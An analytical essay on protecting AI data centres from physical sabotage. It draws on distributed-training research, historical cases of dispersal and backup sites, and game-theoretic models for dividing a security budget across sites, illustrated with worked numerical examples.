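AI companies have so far preferred to build bigger campuses. As of September 2026, *AI data centers*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, covers an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing at only 86 sites. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Operators have nevertheless begun to train across several sites. In his notes, *multicluster training*, Lockwood records OpenAI's confirmation that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5. He also quotes a Microsoft executive's claim that the company's network between AI data centres supports up to 400 terabits a second. Neither statement includes a measurement of how much spreading the work slows training.

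Much of the disadvantage of spreading computing over several sites comes from waiting for data to travel between them. NVIDIA, which makes most of the processors used for training, says that the delay between regions is often 20 milliseconds or more. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates the effect of such delays on a hypothetical training run far larger than any so far, in which 23 sites draw a total of 10 gigawatts and are connected by a 4,800-kilometre fibre network.

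The model in the calculation has 72 trillion parameters, and each training step takes about 4.8 seconds of computing. After every step, neighbouring sites exchange one number for each parameter, or about 1,150 terabits at 16 bits per number. Sending this over a link that carries 6,000 terabits a second takes 0.19 seconds, and the signal takes another 0.024 seconds to cover the distance. The exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds, less than 5 per cent of the computing time, so a 100-day run would last at most five days longer.

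The network linking the sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. Each pair of neighbouring sites would need a link with fifteen times the bandwidth that Microsoft claims for its own network. The estimate shows that distance alone does not rule out a run spread over several sites, but nobody has built such a network.

Under this arrangement, an attacker could interrupt the run at any site. If 23 sites are each available 99 per cent of the time, independently, all 23 are available at once only 79 per cent of the time. But if one site failed, engineers could restart the run from its last saved state on the other 22, with about 4 per cent less computing on average. Owners of a single campus suffer fewer interruptions but can lose all their computing at once. Epoch AI lists the additional points of failure among the reasons companies are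 likely to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power for them.

Guarding the sites also becomes more expensive. The 55-person force described earlier would cost $8.25 million a year at one campus, and a force of that size at each of 23 sites would cost about $190 million a year. After a little over two years, guarding the 23 sites would have cost more than the network.

Researchers at Google have been developing training methods that need less communication between sites. In the first, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites combine their changes. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that DiLoCo cut communication by a factor of more than 100 in tests with models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The resulting models were slightly better than those from conventional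 training.

Sites using DiLoCo rarely exchange data, but each exchange covers the whole model, so the links still need a high peak capacity. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) cuts the bandwidth needed by two orders of magnitude by sending the model in pieces and compressing what the sites exchange. The sites still had to stay synchronised, however, so one failure could delay the others.

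*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Its method divides the chips into groups that train separately, and a central program called the syncer combines their work. The syncer needs results from only a minimum number of groups, which was one out of eight in most of the experiments. The groups therefore form a best-shot system, though less computing gets done while any are missing.

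A test of the method simulated 1.2 million chips each failing about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds overall. The chips spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent under a conventional method that drops failed chips and carries on with the rest. The resulting models, with 5 billion parameters, did about equally well. Those trained with the new method averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, against 69.7 and 59.4 for the conventional ones.

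Waiting for fewer groups can make the model worse, though. In another experiment, which mixed faster and slower chips, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time when the syncer waited for all eight groups. When it waited only for the first group to report, this rose to 100 per cent, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for more groups after the first raised the score to 37.0 with no loss of useful time.

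This is the best evidence so far that a training run need not be a weakest-link system. But it covers only models of up to 9 billion parameters, and the largest current models are far bigger. The simulated faults also struck chips at random, whereas a saboteur might disable a whole site for months.

The training sites still share the syncer. Douillard and colleagues split it across several ordinary computers, which fail less often than AI chips, but if all these computers were in one building, that building would be a single point of failure, like the shared power supply in the worked example. The syncer needs little equipment, so an owner could duplicate it or guard it heavily for far less than it would cost to do the same for the training sites.

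### German aircraft factories in 1944

Germany dispersed its aircraft production under much heavier attack. In the last week of February 1944, Allied bombers dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on German aircraft plants, and in the following weeks they hit every known plant. The German authorities split 27 large complexes into more than 700 smaller ones, some in tunnels and mines.

The US Strategic Bombing Survey found in its *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) that German aircraft production recovered quickly from the bombing. The German air force accepted more aircraft in March 1944 than in January. Over all of 1944 it accepted 39,807, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before the plants came under attack.

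Dispersal was not the only cause of this. A new body called the Fighter Staff took over fighter production in March 1944, lengthened working hours and concentrated on fewer types of aircraft. Machine tools also survived the bombing better than the buildings around them.

The Survey also found drawbacks to dispersal. Plants lost production while they moved, and small plants were less efficient than large ones. Parts now had to travel between factories, so the industry suffered more when the Allies bombed the railways later in the year.

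The bombers also moved on to the synthetic-oil plants, which were too big to hide or scatter easily. According to the Survey, the plants' output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September. The factories kept delivering aircraft, but the German air force no longer had the fuel to use them properly. Security planners use the term "target substitution" for such a shift from a better-defended target to another. An AI company that scatters its computers but leaves them dependent on one grid or a few cables gives saboteurs reason to attack the grid or the cables instead.

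### How far away a bank's back-up should be

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American financial regulators had to decide how much separation between sites was enough. Some firms in lower Manhattan had found that their main and back-up sites relied on the same local telecoms and transport. In a draft paper published in August 2002, the regulators asked whether they should require a minimum distance between main and back-up sites, and suggested 200 to 300 miles as an example.

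Many financial firms objected, partly for technical reasons. To keep two copies of its accounts identical at all times, a bank has to hold each transaction until the distant site confirms it. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so the round trip to a back-up site 300 miles (480 kilometres) away adds at least 4.8 milliseconds to every confirmation. Banks at the time could do this reliably only over distances well below 100 miles. Beyond that they could send copies with a delay, but might then lose the last transactions before a disaster. New York politicians objected that jobs would leave the city along with the back-up sites.

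The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Securities and Exchange Commission settled the dispute in April 2003 with their *Interagency Paper on Sound Practices to Strengthen the Resilience of the U.S. Financial System*. They said a back-up site should not depend on the same transport, telecoms, water or electricity as the main one, and should be able to operate even if an evacuation made the main site's staff unavailable, but they set no minimum distance between the two. Organisations that clear and settle payments and trades should aim to recover within two hours, and the largest firms in critical markets within four.

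The choice soon looked justified when a single blackout in August 2003 cut off both New York and Cleveland, about 400 miles apart. A New York bank with its back-up in Cleveland would have satisfied a 300-mile rule and still had both sites running on generators. But the rule the regulators chose is harder to check than a distance. To find out whether its two sites share a power source, a bank has to ask the utilities that own the lines.

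## Dividing a security budget when the attacker chooses the target

A saboteur can change targets, as the Allied bombers did in 1944, so an owner with several sites has to consider where the saboteur will go after seeing which are guarded. Researchers have studied this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### Making the worst loss as small as possible

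In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007), the political scientist Robert Powell analyses a defender who divides a budget among sites before the attacker chooses a target. The attacker sees the division, then strikes the site with the highest expected damage, which is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds.

Suppose an owner has three sites, and a successful attack would cost $100 million at the campus, $60 million at the hub and $20 million at the annexe. The owner has 10 units of security budget, and spending r units on a site cuts the attacker's chance of success there to 1 − r/10. The table gives the expected damage, in millions of dollars, under four plans.

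| Plan | Units spent (campus, hub, annexe) | Campus | Hub | Annexe | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 66.7 | 40 | 13.3 | 66.7 |
| Campus only | 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| In proportion to value | 5.56, 3.33, 1.11 | 44.4 | 40 | 17.8 | 44.4 |
| Minmax | 6.25, 3.75, 0 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 20 | 37.5 |

The bottom row is the minmax allocation, which divides the budget so that the worst loss an attacker can choose is as small as possible. The owner starts with the site where the expected damage is highest. The first 4 units go to the campus and reduce its expected damage from 100 to 60, the same as the hub's. After that, the owner has to protect both sites together, because the attacker would choose whichever had the higher expected damage. Lowering both by one point takes 0.1 units at the campus and 0.167 at the hub, so the remaining 6 units lower both by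 22.5 points, to 37.5. No other plan does better, since taking money from either site would raise the expected damage there above 37.5.

The annexe gets nothing because an attacker can gain at most 20 there and 37.5 elsewhere. It would be worth protecting only if the budget exceeded about 14.7 units, which is enough to push the attacker's gain at the other two sites below 20. In general, the owner spends so that V × p = L at every defended site, where V is the loss from a successful attack, p is the chance of success after the spending, and L is the same at each site. Any site with V below L stays undefended.

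Powell argued in an earlier working paper, *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006), that the US Department of Homeland Security divided money according to risk but did not treat terrorists as fully strategic, so it could misallocate much of it. The example shows how this can happen. A planner who thinks an attack equally likely at each site would put all 10 units into the campus, where each unit prevents the most damage, and would forecast an average loss of 26.7. The minmax plan would look worse to this planner, with a forecast loss of 31.7. But an attacker who saw the guards at the campus would go to the hub and cause a loss of 60.

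The attacker may also value the sites differently from the owner. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proves that the defender should then minimise the attacker's maximum gain, as measured by the attacker's own valuation. In Blotto games, two commanders divide their troops between battlefields without seeing each other's plans, and both often have to randomise. Neither side needs to randomise when the defender moves first and the attacker can watch.

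Suppose the hub is famous, so the attacker values it at 100 and the campus at 60, while the owner's losses are unchanged. The owner should now put 6.25 units into the hub and 3.75 into the campus. The attacker's expected gain is then 37.5 at either site, and the owner can make him prefer the hub by slightly reducing its protection. The owner's expected loss from an attack there is 60 × 0.375 = 22.5. But if the owner is wrong about the attacker, who actually wants to do as much harm as possible, the attacker will strike the campus and the expected loss will be 62.5.

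Under the original minmax plan, the owner loses 37.5 against either attacker. An owner would therefore have to be more than 62.5 per cent sure that the attacker prefers the hub before acting on that belief. Ushakov (2006), in *Counter-Terrorism*, proposes minmax as the criterion for defenders who do not know what terrorists intend.

### Police work and accidents

Powell also considers spending on area protection, such as border defence, intelligence and counter-terrorist operations. In the example, one unit spent on guards cuts the attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points at a single site. If each unit spent on area protection instead stopped 7 per cent of all attacks before they reached any site, ten units would stop 70 per cent and leave a worst loss of 30, compared with 37.5 for guards. At 6 per cent, the worst loss would be 40, and guards would be the better choice.

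Police work compares more favourably with guards as the number of valuable sites grows. With forty sites worth 100 each, spending 10 units on guards, split evenly across the sites, would reduce the loss by only 2.5 per cent. Spending the 10 units on police work would do better if each unit stopped more than 0.25 per cent of attacks. *A Two-Sided Optimization for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) applies similar reasoning to air defence, placing interceptors to minimise the worst damage that an attacker who knows their positions can do.

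Powell also considers threats that are partly accidental. Fire-resistant walls, for example, limit the damage from both arson and battery fires. Guarding one site can push an attacker towards another, but it does not make a battery fire there more likely. Suppose an accidental fire is equally likely at each of the three sites, and the owner's spending works as well against fire as against attack. Moving one unit of spending from the hub to the campus then lowers the average loss from a fire by 1.33, but raises the loss from an attack by 6. The move reduces the overall expected loss only if fires are more than 4.5 times as likely as attacks.

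For most data centres they probably are, judging by the public record. An owner should therefore put walls and fire suppression into the most valuable site first, and reserve the minmax rule for measures that work only against attackers, such as guards.

### Sites with too little or too much protection

In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) model a defender who is uncertain about what the attacker wants. The attacker knows his own preferences and can see the defences, while the defender can only assign probabilities to those preferences. Bier (2005) explains the results and what they mean for policy in an earlier report of the same title.

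Leaving a low-value site undefended can be the best choice even if an attack there would certainly succeed. This is more likely when the budget is small and the sites differ widely in value. Bier contrasts this approach with the American practice at the time of guaranteeing each state 0.75 per cent of a federal counter-terrorism fund, regardless of the state's risk.

A site can also be too secure. Suppose an attack on the campus has a 50 per cent chance of success, which the owner cannot reduce, and the owner would lose 100 if it succeeded. The attacker also values the campus at 100, so he expects to gain 50 by attacking it. The annexe is worth 20 to the owner, who thinks the attacker is equally likely to value it at 200, for its symbolism, or at 20.

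If an attack on the annexe has a 10 per cent chance of success, even the attacker who values it at 200 can expect only 20 there. Both kinds of attacker therefore choose the campus, and the owner expects to lose 50. If the owner lets the chance of success at the annexe rise to 30 per cent, the attacker drawn by its symbolism can expect 60 there and chooses it instead, which reduces the owner's expected loss from that attacker to 6. The other kind still chooses the campus. The average of 6 and 50 is 28, so weakening the annexe's protection cuts the owner's expected loss by 44 per cent. A company would struggle to justify this to the annexe's staff. In practice, the result is a reason not to add protection to a minor site that is already hard to attack.

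Bier and colleagues also found that the defender does better by announcing the defences than by hiding them. A defender can always announce the plan that would have been best in secret, so announcing cannot do worse, and it may steer the attacker to a less damaging target. With the famous hub, visible guards held the owner's loss to 22.5. If the guards were hidden, the solution to the game has the attacker striking the campus three times in eight and the hub five times in eight, and the owner's average loss rises to 37.5.

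Protection costs more than it saves when there are too many valuable targets. Suppose an owner has forty identical sites worth 100 each and can spend 2 per site to halve an attacker's chance of success there. Protecting 39 sites saves nothing, because the attacker will strike the fortieth. Protecting all forty costs 80 and saves 50. With more than 25 such sites, the owner does best to protect none.

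The result changes if one site stands out. Bier's example is a country with a large water system in its capital and many small ones elsewhere. Attackers may be as likely to hit one of the small systems as the large one, but the chance that they pick any particular small system is tiny, so the large system may be the only one worth defending.

These results leave out the attacker's option of not attacking. Bier includes it through an opportunity cost, which covers the cost of mounting an attack, the expected punishment and the value of his alternatives. If this opportunity cost is 40 in the three-site example, the minmax plan deters him altogether, but spending in proportion to value does not, because an attack on the campus is still worth 44.4 to him. Raising his opportunity cost does not always make guards more worthwhile, because once it is above 100 he will not attack even if there are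 no guards.

### One attack, visible defences and diminishing returns

The examples of Powell's rule and Bier's results assume that the attacker strikes only once and can see every defence. Bier and colleagues also assume that each extra unit of spending reduces an attack's chance of success by no more than the unit before it, and that no finite budget makes a site perfectly safe. In the simpler three-site example, every unit has the same effect and ten units stop all attacks on a site.

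The assumption of a single attack matters most. If a group can strike two of the three sites on the same night, the joint loss under the minmax plan for one attack can reach 75. Spending 8 units on the campus and 2 on the hub leaves expected damage of 20, 48 and 20, so the largest joint loss from two sites is 68. If the group can strike all three sites, the owner should spend everything on the campus, which leaves a loss of 80, compared with 95 under the original plan. In this example, the case for concentrating protection gets stronger as the attacker becomes able to hit more sites at once.

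The assumption of diminishing returns fails when protection has fixed costs. If each site needed 8 units before its guards could stop anyone, spending 6.25 on one and 3.75 on the other would protect neither site and leave a worst loss of 100.

### Why a ranked list of critical assets can mislead

The three sites in the example are independent, so losing the hub does not change the damage from losing the campus. The parts of a power grid or a data centre depend on one another. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, therefore use a defender-attacker-defender model with three moves:

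min over w, max over x, min over y of the cost of running the system

The defender first chooses w, the parts to protect. The attacker then chooses x, the parts to hit, within his resources. Finally, the defender chooses y, how to run what still works, for instance by sending power over other lines. The cost includes a penalty for every customer left without supply. The minmax rule for separate sites needs only the first two moves, because the damage from an attack on each site is known in advance.

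Brown and colleagues tried the model on a hypothetical 69-line power grid that engineers use for testing. The attacker could disable four lines, and the defender could make eight invulnerable. With no lines protected, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour, at $1,000 for each megawatt-hour that customers did not receive.

The best plan protects only two of the four lines in that attack and limits the cost of the worst remaining attack to $421,028 an hour. A planner's natural reaction would be to protect all four and then spend what was left as well as possible, but the worst remaining attack would then cost $538,192 an hour, almost 28 per cent more. That plan spends money on two lines that the attacker would no longer choose once the defender had protected the right ones.

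Planners often rank critical assets by importance and protect as many as they can afford, starting from the top. Brown and colleagues object that the best pair of assets to protect may not include the best single one. In their analogy, a town with one bomb-disposal truck should keep it in the centre, but a town with two may do best to keep them at two other locations.

Ranking also fails for duplicate parts, such as two power feeds that can each carry the full load. A list that ranks parts by the damage from losing each one alone would put both feeds at the bottom, although losing both shuts the building down. Once the owner has made one feed safe, protecting the other matters much less.

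In 2006 Brown and colleagues could solve the full three-move problem only for systems of modest size. They also assumed that the attacker understands the system perfectly, and defended this as prudent because an attacker who knows less cannot do more damage. The number of simultaneous attacks is a guess, so they advise planners to run the model with several values.

Planners can also use the final move to value preparation for repairs. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security*, a paper with a related model, includes defences such as vaccine stockpiles, which let a government limit the harm after an attack. Spare transformers and chillers would do the same for a data centre.

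### When the attacker decides how many targets to hit

*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) models an attacker who chooses how many attacks to make. Neither side sees the other's choices before committing its forces, and the side that sends more to a target wins it. The attacker needs to break only one network to succeed, so the defender has to hold them all. Some are weakest-link networks, which fail if any target is lost, and others are best-shot networks, which fail only if every target is lost.

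In every solution the attacker goes after at most one network, though the defender cannot predict which. He attacks a single part of it if it is a weakest-link system, but has to attack every part if it is a best-shot system. These results give some support for assuming a single attack, at least when the parts are not duplicated. But they depend on the attacker gaining nothing from breaking a second network, which is not true of armed forces trying to disrupt a whole country.

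Kovenock and Roberson measure the defender's strength by a ratio:

α = value to the defender ÷ (value to the attacker × exposure)

The exposure calculation counts a weakest-link network with n parts as n and a best-shot network with n parts as 1/n. If α is above 1, the attacker stays away with probability 1 − 1/α.

A data centre with one substation, one cooling plant and one fibre entry has an exposure of 3. If keeping it running is worth six times as much to the owner as stopping it is to the attacker, α is 2 and the attacker stays away half the time. Duplicating all three parts turns them into three best-shot pairs with a total exposure of 1.5. This raises α to 4, and the attacker stays away three-quarters of the time. In this model, redundancy deters attacks as well as limiting their damage.

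If α is below 1, the defender leaves everything unguarded with probability 1 − α, because matching the attacker everywhere would cost more than it is worth. When the defender protects a best-shot system, guarding one of the duplicates is enough, provided it is chosen at random so that the attacker cannot avoid it. An owner can vary patrols in this way but not walls, which anyone nearby can see.

### Do attackers really choose so carefully?

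Some evidence shows that attackers switch to other targets when one becomes harder to hit. *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice of Attack* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) cites work by Enders and Sandler, who found that terrorists moved from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping after airports installed metal detectors. It also cites Brandt and Sandler, who found that attackers turned more to businesses and private individuals as governments and armed forces improved their defences.

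This is good evidence that target substitution happens, but it concerns broad types of attack and is little help in estimating how many saboteurs would move from one data centre to another. The public record of attacks on data centres is too short to answer that question.

Individual attackers often choose their targets badly. A Texan arrested in 2021, for example, greatly overestimated what destroying one data centre would do to the internet. Others may pick a site because it is nearby or famous.

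In the three-site example, planning for careful attackers adds little to the loss if they turn out to be careless. Against an attacker who picks a site at random, the minmax plan leaves an average loss of 31.7, which is 5 more than the 26.7 left by guarding only the campus. But if the attacker chooses carefully, guarding only the campus leaves a loss 22.5 higher than the minmax plan does. The minmax plan is therefore the better choice if more than about 18 per cent of attackers choose carefully.

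An attacker who wants the prestige of beating strong defences is a harder problem, because guards could make a site more attractive to him. Minmax allocation relies on guards making a site less attractive. Mathews and Lowenberg leave such attackers out of their model, as do Bier and colleagues.

### Secrecy and decoys

Bier points out that secrecy becomes more useful when a defence comes in whole units, such as air marshals, who cannot be on every flight, and she does not conclude from her model that owners should publish everything. The same is true of a single patrol that has to cover two equally valuable data centres. An attacker who knows where the patrol will be tonight can go to the other site. If the owner chooses the site at random and keeps the choice secret, the attacker will run into the patrol half the time.

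Decoys can work when attackers do not know which sites matter. Bier gives the example of "honey pots", computers set up to look valuable so that hackers waste their time on them. She also warns that an attacker who wants to hit what the owner values most may work out what that is from where the guards are. The owner might then do better to hide some protection, or to guard something unimportant.

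Protecting a site can reveal that it is weak as well as that it is valuable. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) studies a defender who knows which sites are weak and an attacker who does not. Extra guards at a weak site reduce the damage if it is attacked, but may also show the attacker that it is weak. When weak sites are no easier to improve than strong ones, the defender usually does best to divide the money as if all sites were equally vulnerable. When weak sites are easier to improve, strengthening them may be worth the risk of revealing which they are.

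Hiding defences from an attacker can make them much more effective, but the advantage may not last. In a model of border patrols, Brown and colleagues estimated an 11 per cent chance of detecting an intruder who could see the defences, even with two checkpoints, sensors and a helicopter. Hidden sensors and surprise roadblocks raised the chance to 60 per cent. The researchers put little trust in the absolute figures and expected intruders to catch on after a while. Mathews and Lowenberg cite later models in which secrecy is also best, including some in which neither side knows the other's capabilities.

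These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an owner can let attackers see that an important site is strongly guarded while hiding patrol times, cable routes and the results of vulnerability tests. Visible guards may lead an attacker to choose another target, but a cable map would help him attack whichever target he chose.

### Too many targets to protect

In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart question whether much of this spending is worthwhile. They argue that targets are so numerous, and attacks so rare, that the chance of an attack on any particular target is close to zero, so a measure that protects only one will rarely save as much as it costs. They ask how likely an attack would have to be for the measure to break even, and whether anyone seriously believes it is that likely.

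Bier reaches a similar conclusion for targets that are numerous and much alike, calling the defence of large numbers of individual assets "a hopeless task". There is also some evidence that governments have overspent. Mathews and Lowenberg cite an estimate by Sandler, Arce and Enders that the increase in counter-terrorism spending in 2002 and 2003 produced only five to eight cents of benefit for each dollar. That is an average over many programmes, so a few could still have been worth their cost.

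The best reply is that attackers prefer some targets to others. If a successful attack costs $1 billion, the 55-person guard force described earlier pays for itself only at sites whose chance of being attacked is above about 1.15 per cent a year. One attack a year, equally likely at each of 6,000 data centres, would give each site a chance of less than 0.02 per cent. If attackers chose only among the 86 AI sites in Epoch AI's database, each site's chance would be about 1.16 per cent, barely enough to justify the force.

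Even this narrow gain would disappear if the guards led attackers to choose an 87th site that mattered as much. One attack a year on those 86 sites is also far more than the public record suggests. But if an attack caused a loss of $10 billion, one every ten years would be enough to justify the guards, so Mueller and Stewart's argument does not rule out heavy protection at the sites where an attack would cost the most.

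Another reply is that the chance of an attack depends partly on the protection already in place. If owners removed their guards because attacks were rare, attacks might become more common. Nobody knows how large this effect is for data centres, so an owner cannot use it to justify any particular amount of spending. Bier's own answer to having many targets is to make attacks harder to carry out, for example through better intelligence, which does not require guessing which site will be attacked next.

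## When guarding a few sites beats guarding many

Minmax allocation divides a budget among existing sites. An owner who is still building can also choose how many sites to have, and therefore how thinly to spread the guards. The case for a few heavily guarded sites rests on four premises: that protection has a high fixed cost, so a little money at each of many sites buys no security; that guards can defeat the likely attacker; that the owner can gather most of what matters in a few places; and that the owner can bear the loss of whatever is elsewhere.

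### An illustrative model of one attack

The numbers in this model are invented. An owner has computing worth 100 and a security budget of 12, and splits both equally between n sites. Each site must spend 2 before its protection has any effect. An attacker then strikes one site, and the average loss is

loss = (100/n) × exp(−max(0, 12/n − 2)/c)

where exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. The first part, 100/n, is the value at the site. The rest is the attacker's chance of success, which starts at 1 and falls by the same proportion with every unit that the site spends beyond the fixed cost. The constant c measures how weak the guards are. When c is 2, each extra unit cuts the attacker's chance by 39 per cent. When c is 20, it cuts it by only 5 per cent.

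With two sites and strong guards, for example, each site gets 6 units, of which 4 count. The attacker's chance of success is exp(−2), or 13.5 per cent, and a successful attack would destroy 50, so the average loss is 6.8.

| Sites | Loss with strong guards (c = 2) | Loss with weak guards (c = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 15.2 | 23.8 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 12 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
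| 150 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When guards are strong, spreading out over a few sites is the worst choice. With six sites, fixed costs use up the whole budget and every attack succeeds. Beyond six, extra sites help because each holds less, but the owner needs about 150 sites to match the single guarded site. When guards are weak, a single site is the worst choice, and adding even a second one helps.

Keeping everything at one guarded site loses less on average than splitting it equally among n unguarded sites if the attacker's chance of success at the guarded site is below 1/n. The invented data centre whose guards took four minutes to respond stopped 72 per cent of attacks, so keeping everything there would lose an average of 28 per cent of the total. Three unguarded sites would lose 33 per cent and four would lose 25 per cent. To beat twelve unguarded sites, the data centre would have to stop almost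 92 per cent of attacks, but guards who lose one fight in five can stop at most 80 per cent.

### Fixed costs and the strength of the guards

Companies can share some of the fixed cost by having one alarm centre watch several sites by video, or one response team cover sites that are close together. If sharing removed the fixed cost, six sites with strong guards would lose 6.1 on average instead of 16.7. A single site would still lose only 0.2, because each unit cuts the attacker's remaining chance by 39 per cent, and the single site would have twelve units while each of the six would have two. In this model the strength of the guards matters more than the fixed cost.

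But that result depends on the formula. Researchers often write the attacker's chance of success as A/(A + x), where A is the attacker's effort and x is the defender's spending. Here, heavy spending at one site runs into diminishing returns much sooner. With A equal to 2 and no fixed cost, the average loss falls from 14.3 at one site to 12.5 at two and 8.3 at six, so dispersal helps from the start. Real protection probably follows neither curve. In Sandia's method, effectiveness jumps once the guards can arrive in time, then levels off at their chance of winning the fight.

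The guards must also be strong enough for the attackers they face. Hausken (2014), in *Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain*, finds that the best level of effort for a defender first rises with the attacker's resources and then falls, because a weak attacker calls for little protection and protecting against an overwhelming one isn't worth the effort.

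Most owners face a mixture of attackers. Suppose strong guards stop nearly all ordinary intruders but cannot stop some share of attacks, such as those by insiders or drones. If that share exceeds about 8 per cent, one guarded site does worse than twelve unguarded ones. Even shooting a drone down may not save the building. In March 2026, debris from a downed drone damaged an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

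### Gathering value, and bearing the loss of the rest

AI companies can gather a great deal of computing on one campus, but where they can do so often depends on power and permits. IAPS expects these constraints to push many AI data centres outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for more data centres to increase redundancy and the supply of computing, and for faster permitting and power generation so that companies can build them.

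Putting everything in one site also means that a single accident, such as a fire, can destroy it all. The average loss from fire is the same as with twelve sites if each site has the same chance of burning down in a year, because twelve sites have twelve times as many fires and each does a twelfth of the damage.

The case for concentrated protection is strongest when sites differ in value. Suppose that one campus holds 75 of the 100 and five small sites hold 5 each. If the owner splits the budget equally, fixed costs use it all up, and an attacker can destroy the 75. If the owner instead spends 7.4 units on strong guards at the campus, the expected loss from an attack there falls to 5, the same as the loss from destroying a small site. More guards would not reduce the attacker's best result further, because protecting all five small sites would take 10 units before it had any effect. The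 owner would do better to spend the remaining 4.6 units on spare parts or back-ups.

Whether the owner can bear a loss of 5 depends on what else relies on the small site. If the site runs the login service for the campus, losing it stops the campus too, so the owner has undervalued it. South Korean officials made a similar mistake when they gave low grades to systems that lives depended on. The loss also triples, to 15, if a group hits three small sites in one night.

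### Several attacks, and sites that need one another

Hausken defends the usual assumption of a single attack. He argues that defenders raise their guard after the first attack, so a second has to come at almost the same moment, and many attackers can't coordinate strikes on distant places. Organised groups and armed forces sometimes can, so the next table gives the average loss from three simultaneous attacks on different sites, or from one attack per site if there are fewer than three sites. It also gives the loss from one attack on a system that stops completely when any site falls, as a synchronised training run does.

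| Sites | Three attacks, strong guards | Three attacks, weak guards | Any site stops everything, strong guards | Any site stops everything, weak guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 60.7 | 0.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 81.9 | 13.5 | 81.9 |
| 4 | 45.5 | 71.3 | 60.7 | 95.1 |
| 6 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 100 |

With strong guards, the single site looks even better when there are three attacks. With weak guards, an owner who moves from one site to two or four now loses more, and needs five sites before dispersal reduces the loss. But this comparison understates the risk to a single site, because it leaves two of the three teams with nothing to attack. If all three attacked the site separately, the loss would rise to 2 with strong guards and to 94 with weak ones.

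In the weakest-link case, where losing any one site stops everything, a single site is best however weak the guards are, because each added site gives the attacker another way to cause the whole loss. Real training runs are less fragile, since engineers can restart them on the remaining sites. The loss from one attack on a real run therefore lies between the figure in the first table and the one in the right half of this table. With two sites and strong guards, it is between 6.8 and 13.5.

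### Splitting a system or protecting it whole

The model leaves out deterrence, because the number of attacks is fixed. It also leaves out shared parts, such as a common substation, although losing such a part could stop every site. It does not include repair time, or the land and grid connections that new sites need. It assumes that there is no spare capacity, so losing any site reduces output, and that the attacker cannot divide his force.

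Kjell Hausken, of the University of Stavanger, and Gregory Levitin, of the Israel Electric Corporation, have studied spare capacity and divided attacks in a series of papers. Hausken and Levitin (2008), in *Efficiency of Even Separation of Parallel Elements with Variable Contest Intensity*, have the attacker and the defender each spread a fixed resource equally over N parts. The attacker's chance of destroying a part is

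v = T^m / (T^m + t^m)

where T is his effort at that part, t is the defender's, and m measures how much a small advantage in strength counts. Without spare capacity, splitting the system achieves nothing, even if it is free. Cutting it into ten pieces cuts both sides' effort at each piece to a tenth, so v stays the same, and the expected damage is always the total capacity multiplied by v. If splitting uses up some of the defender's money, the damage increases.

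In the earlier model, by contrast, dispersal helped immediately when guards were weak, because the attacker could strike only one site. A few intruders who must stay together to get through a door resemble that attacker, while an air force with a hundred drones is closer to the attacker in Hausken and Levitin's model.

Splitting a system may also change m. Distance and small targets make luck matter more, which lowers m and favours the weaker side. If the attacker has twice the defender's resources and m falls from 2 to 1, his chance of success drops from 4/5 to 2/3. But if he has 2 units of resources and the defender has 3, the same change raises his chance from 4/13 to 2/5. An owner stronger than the likely attackers therefore has a reason not to scatter its sites, while a weaker owner may gain by scattering them.

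Spare capacity makes splitting much more attractive. If any one surviving part can meet the whole demand, the attacker has to destroy all N parts, and the expected damage is proportional to v^N. When the two sides have equal resources and m is 1, an undivided system has an even chance of destruction. By Hausken and Levitin's formula, its owner would gain from splitting it into two independent parts as long as the split used less than 59 per cent of the defence budget. For four parts the limit is 81 per cent. These figures exclude the price of the spare computers, because they assume the system already has two or four times the capacity it needs.

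*Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) models a defender who must divide one budget between extra parts and their protection. *Redundancy vs. Protection in Defending Parallel Systems Against Unintentional and Intentional Impacts*, also by Levitin and Hausken, adds accidents and distinguishes protection that works against both accidents and attacks from protection that works against only one. A spare chiller, for instance, helps after either a fire or an attack.

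A site that survives one attack may have to withstand another before repairs are complete. Levitin and Hausken (2013), in *Parallel systems under two sequential attacks with contest intensity variation*, account for this by letting the attacker divide his resources between two attacks. A company that has lost one of its two sites has no redundancy until it rebuilds, so it may need to move guards to the surviving site the same day.

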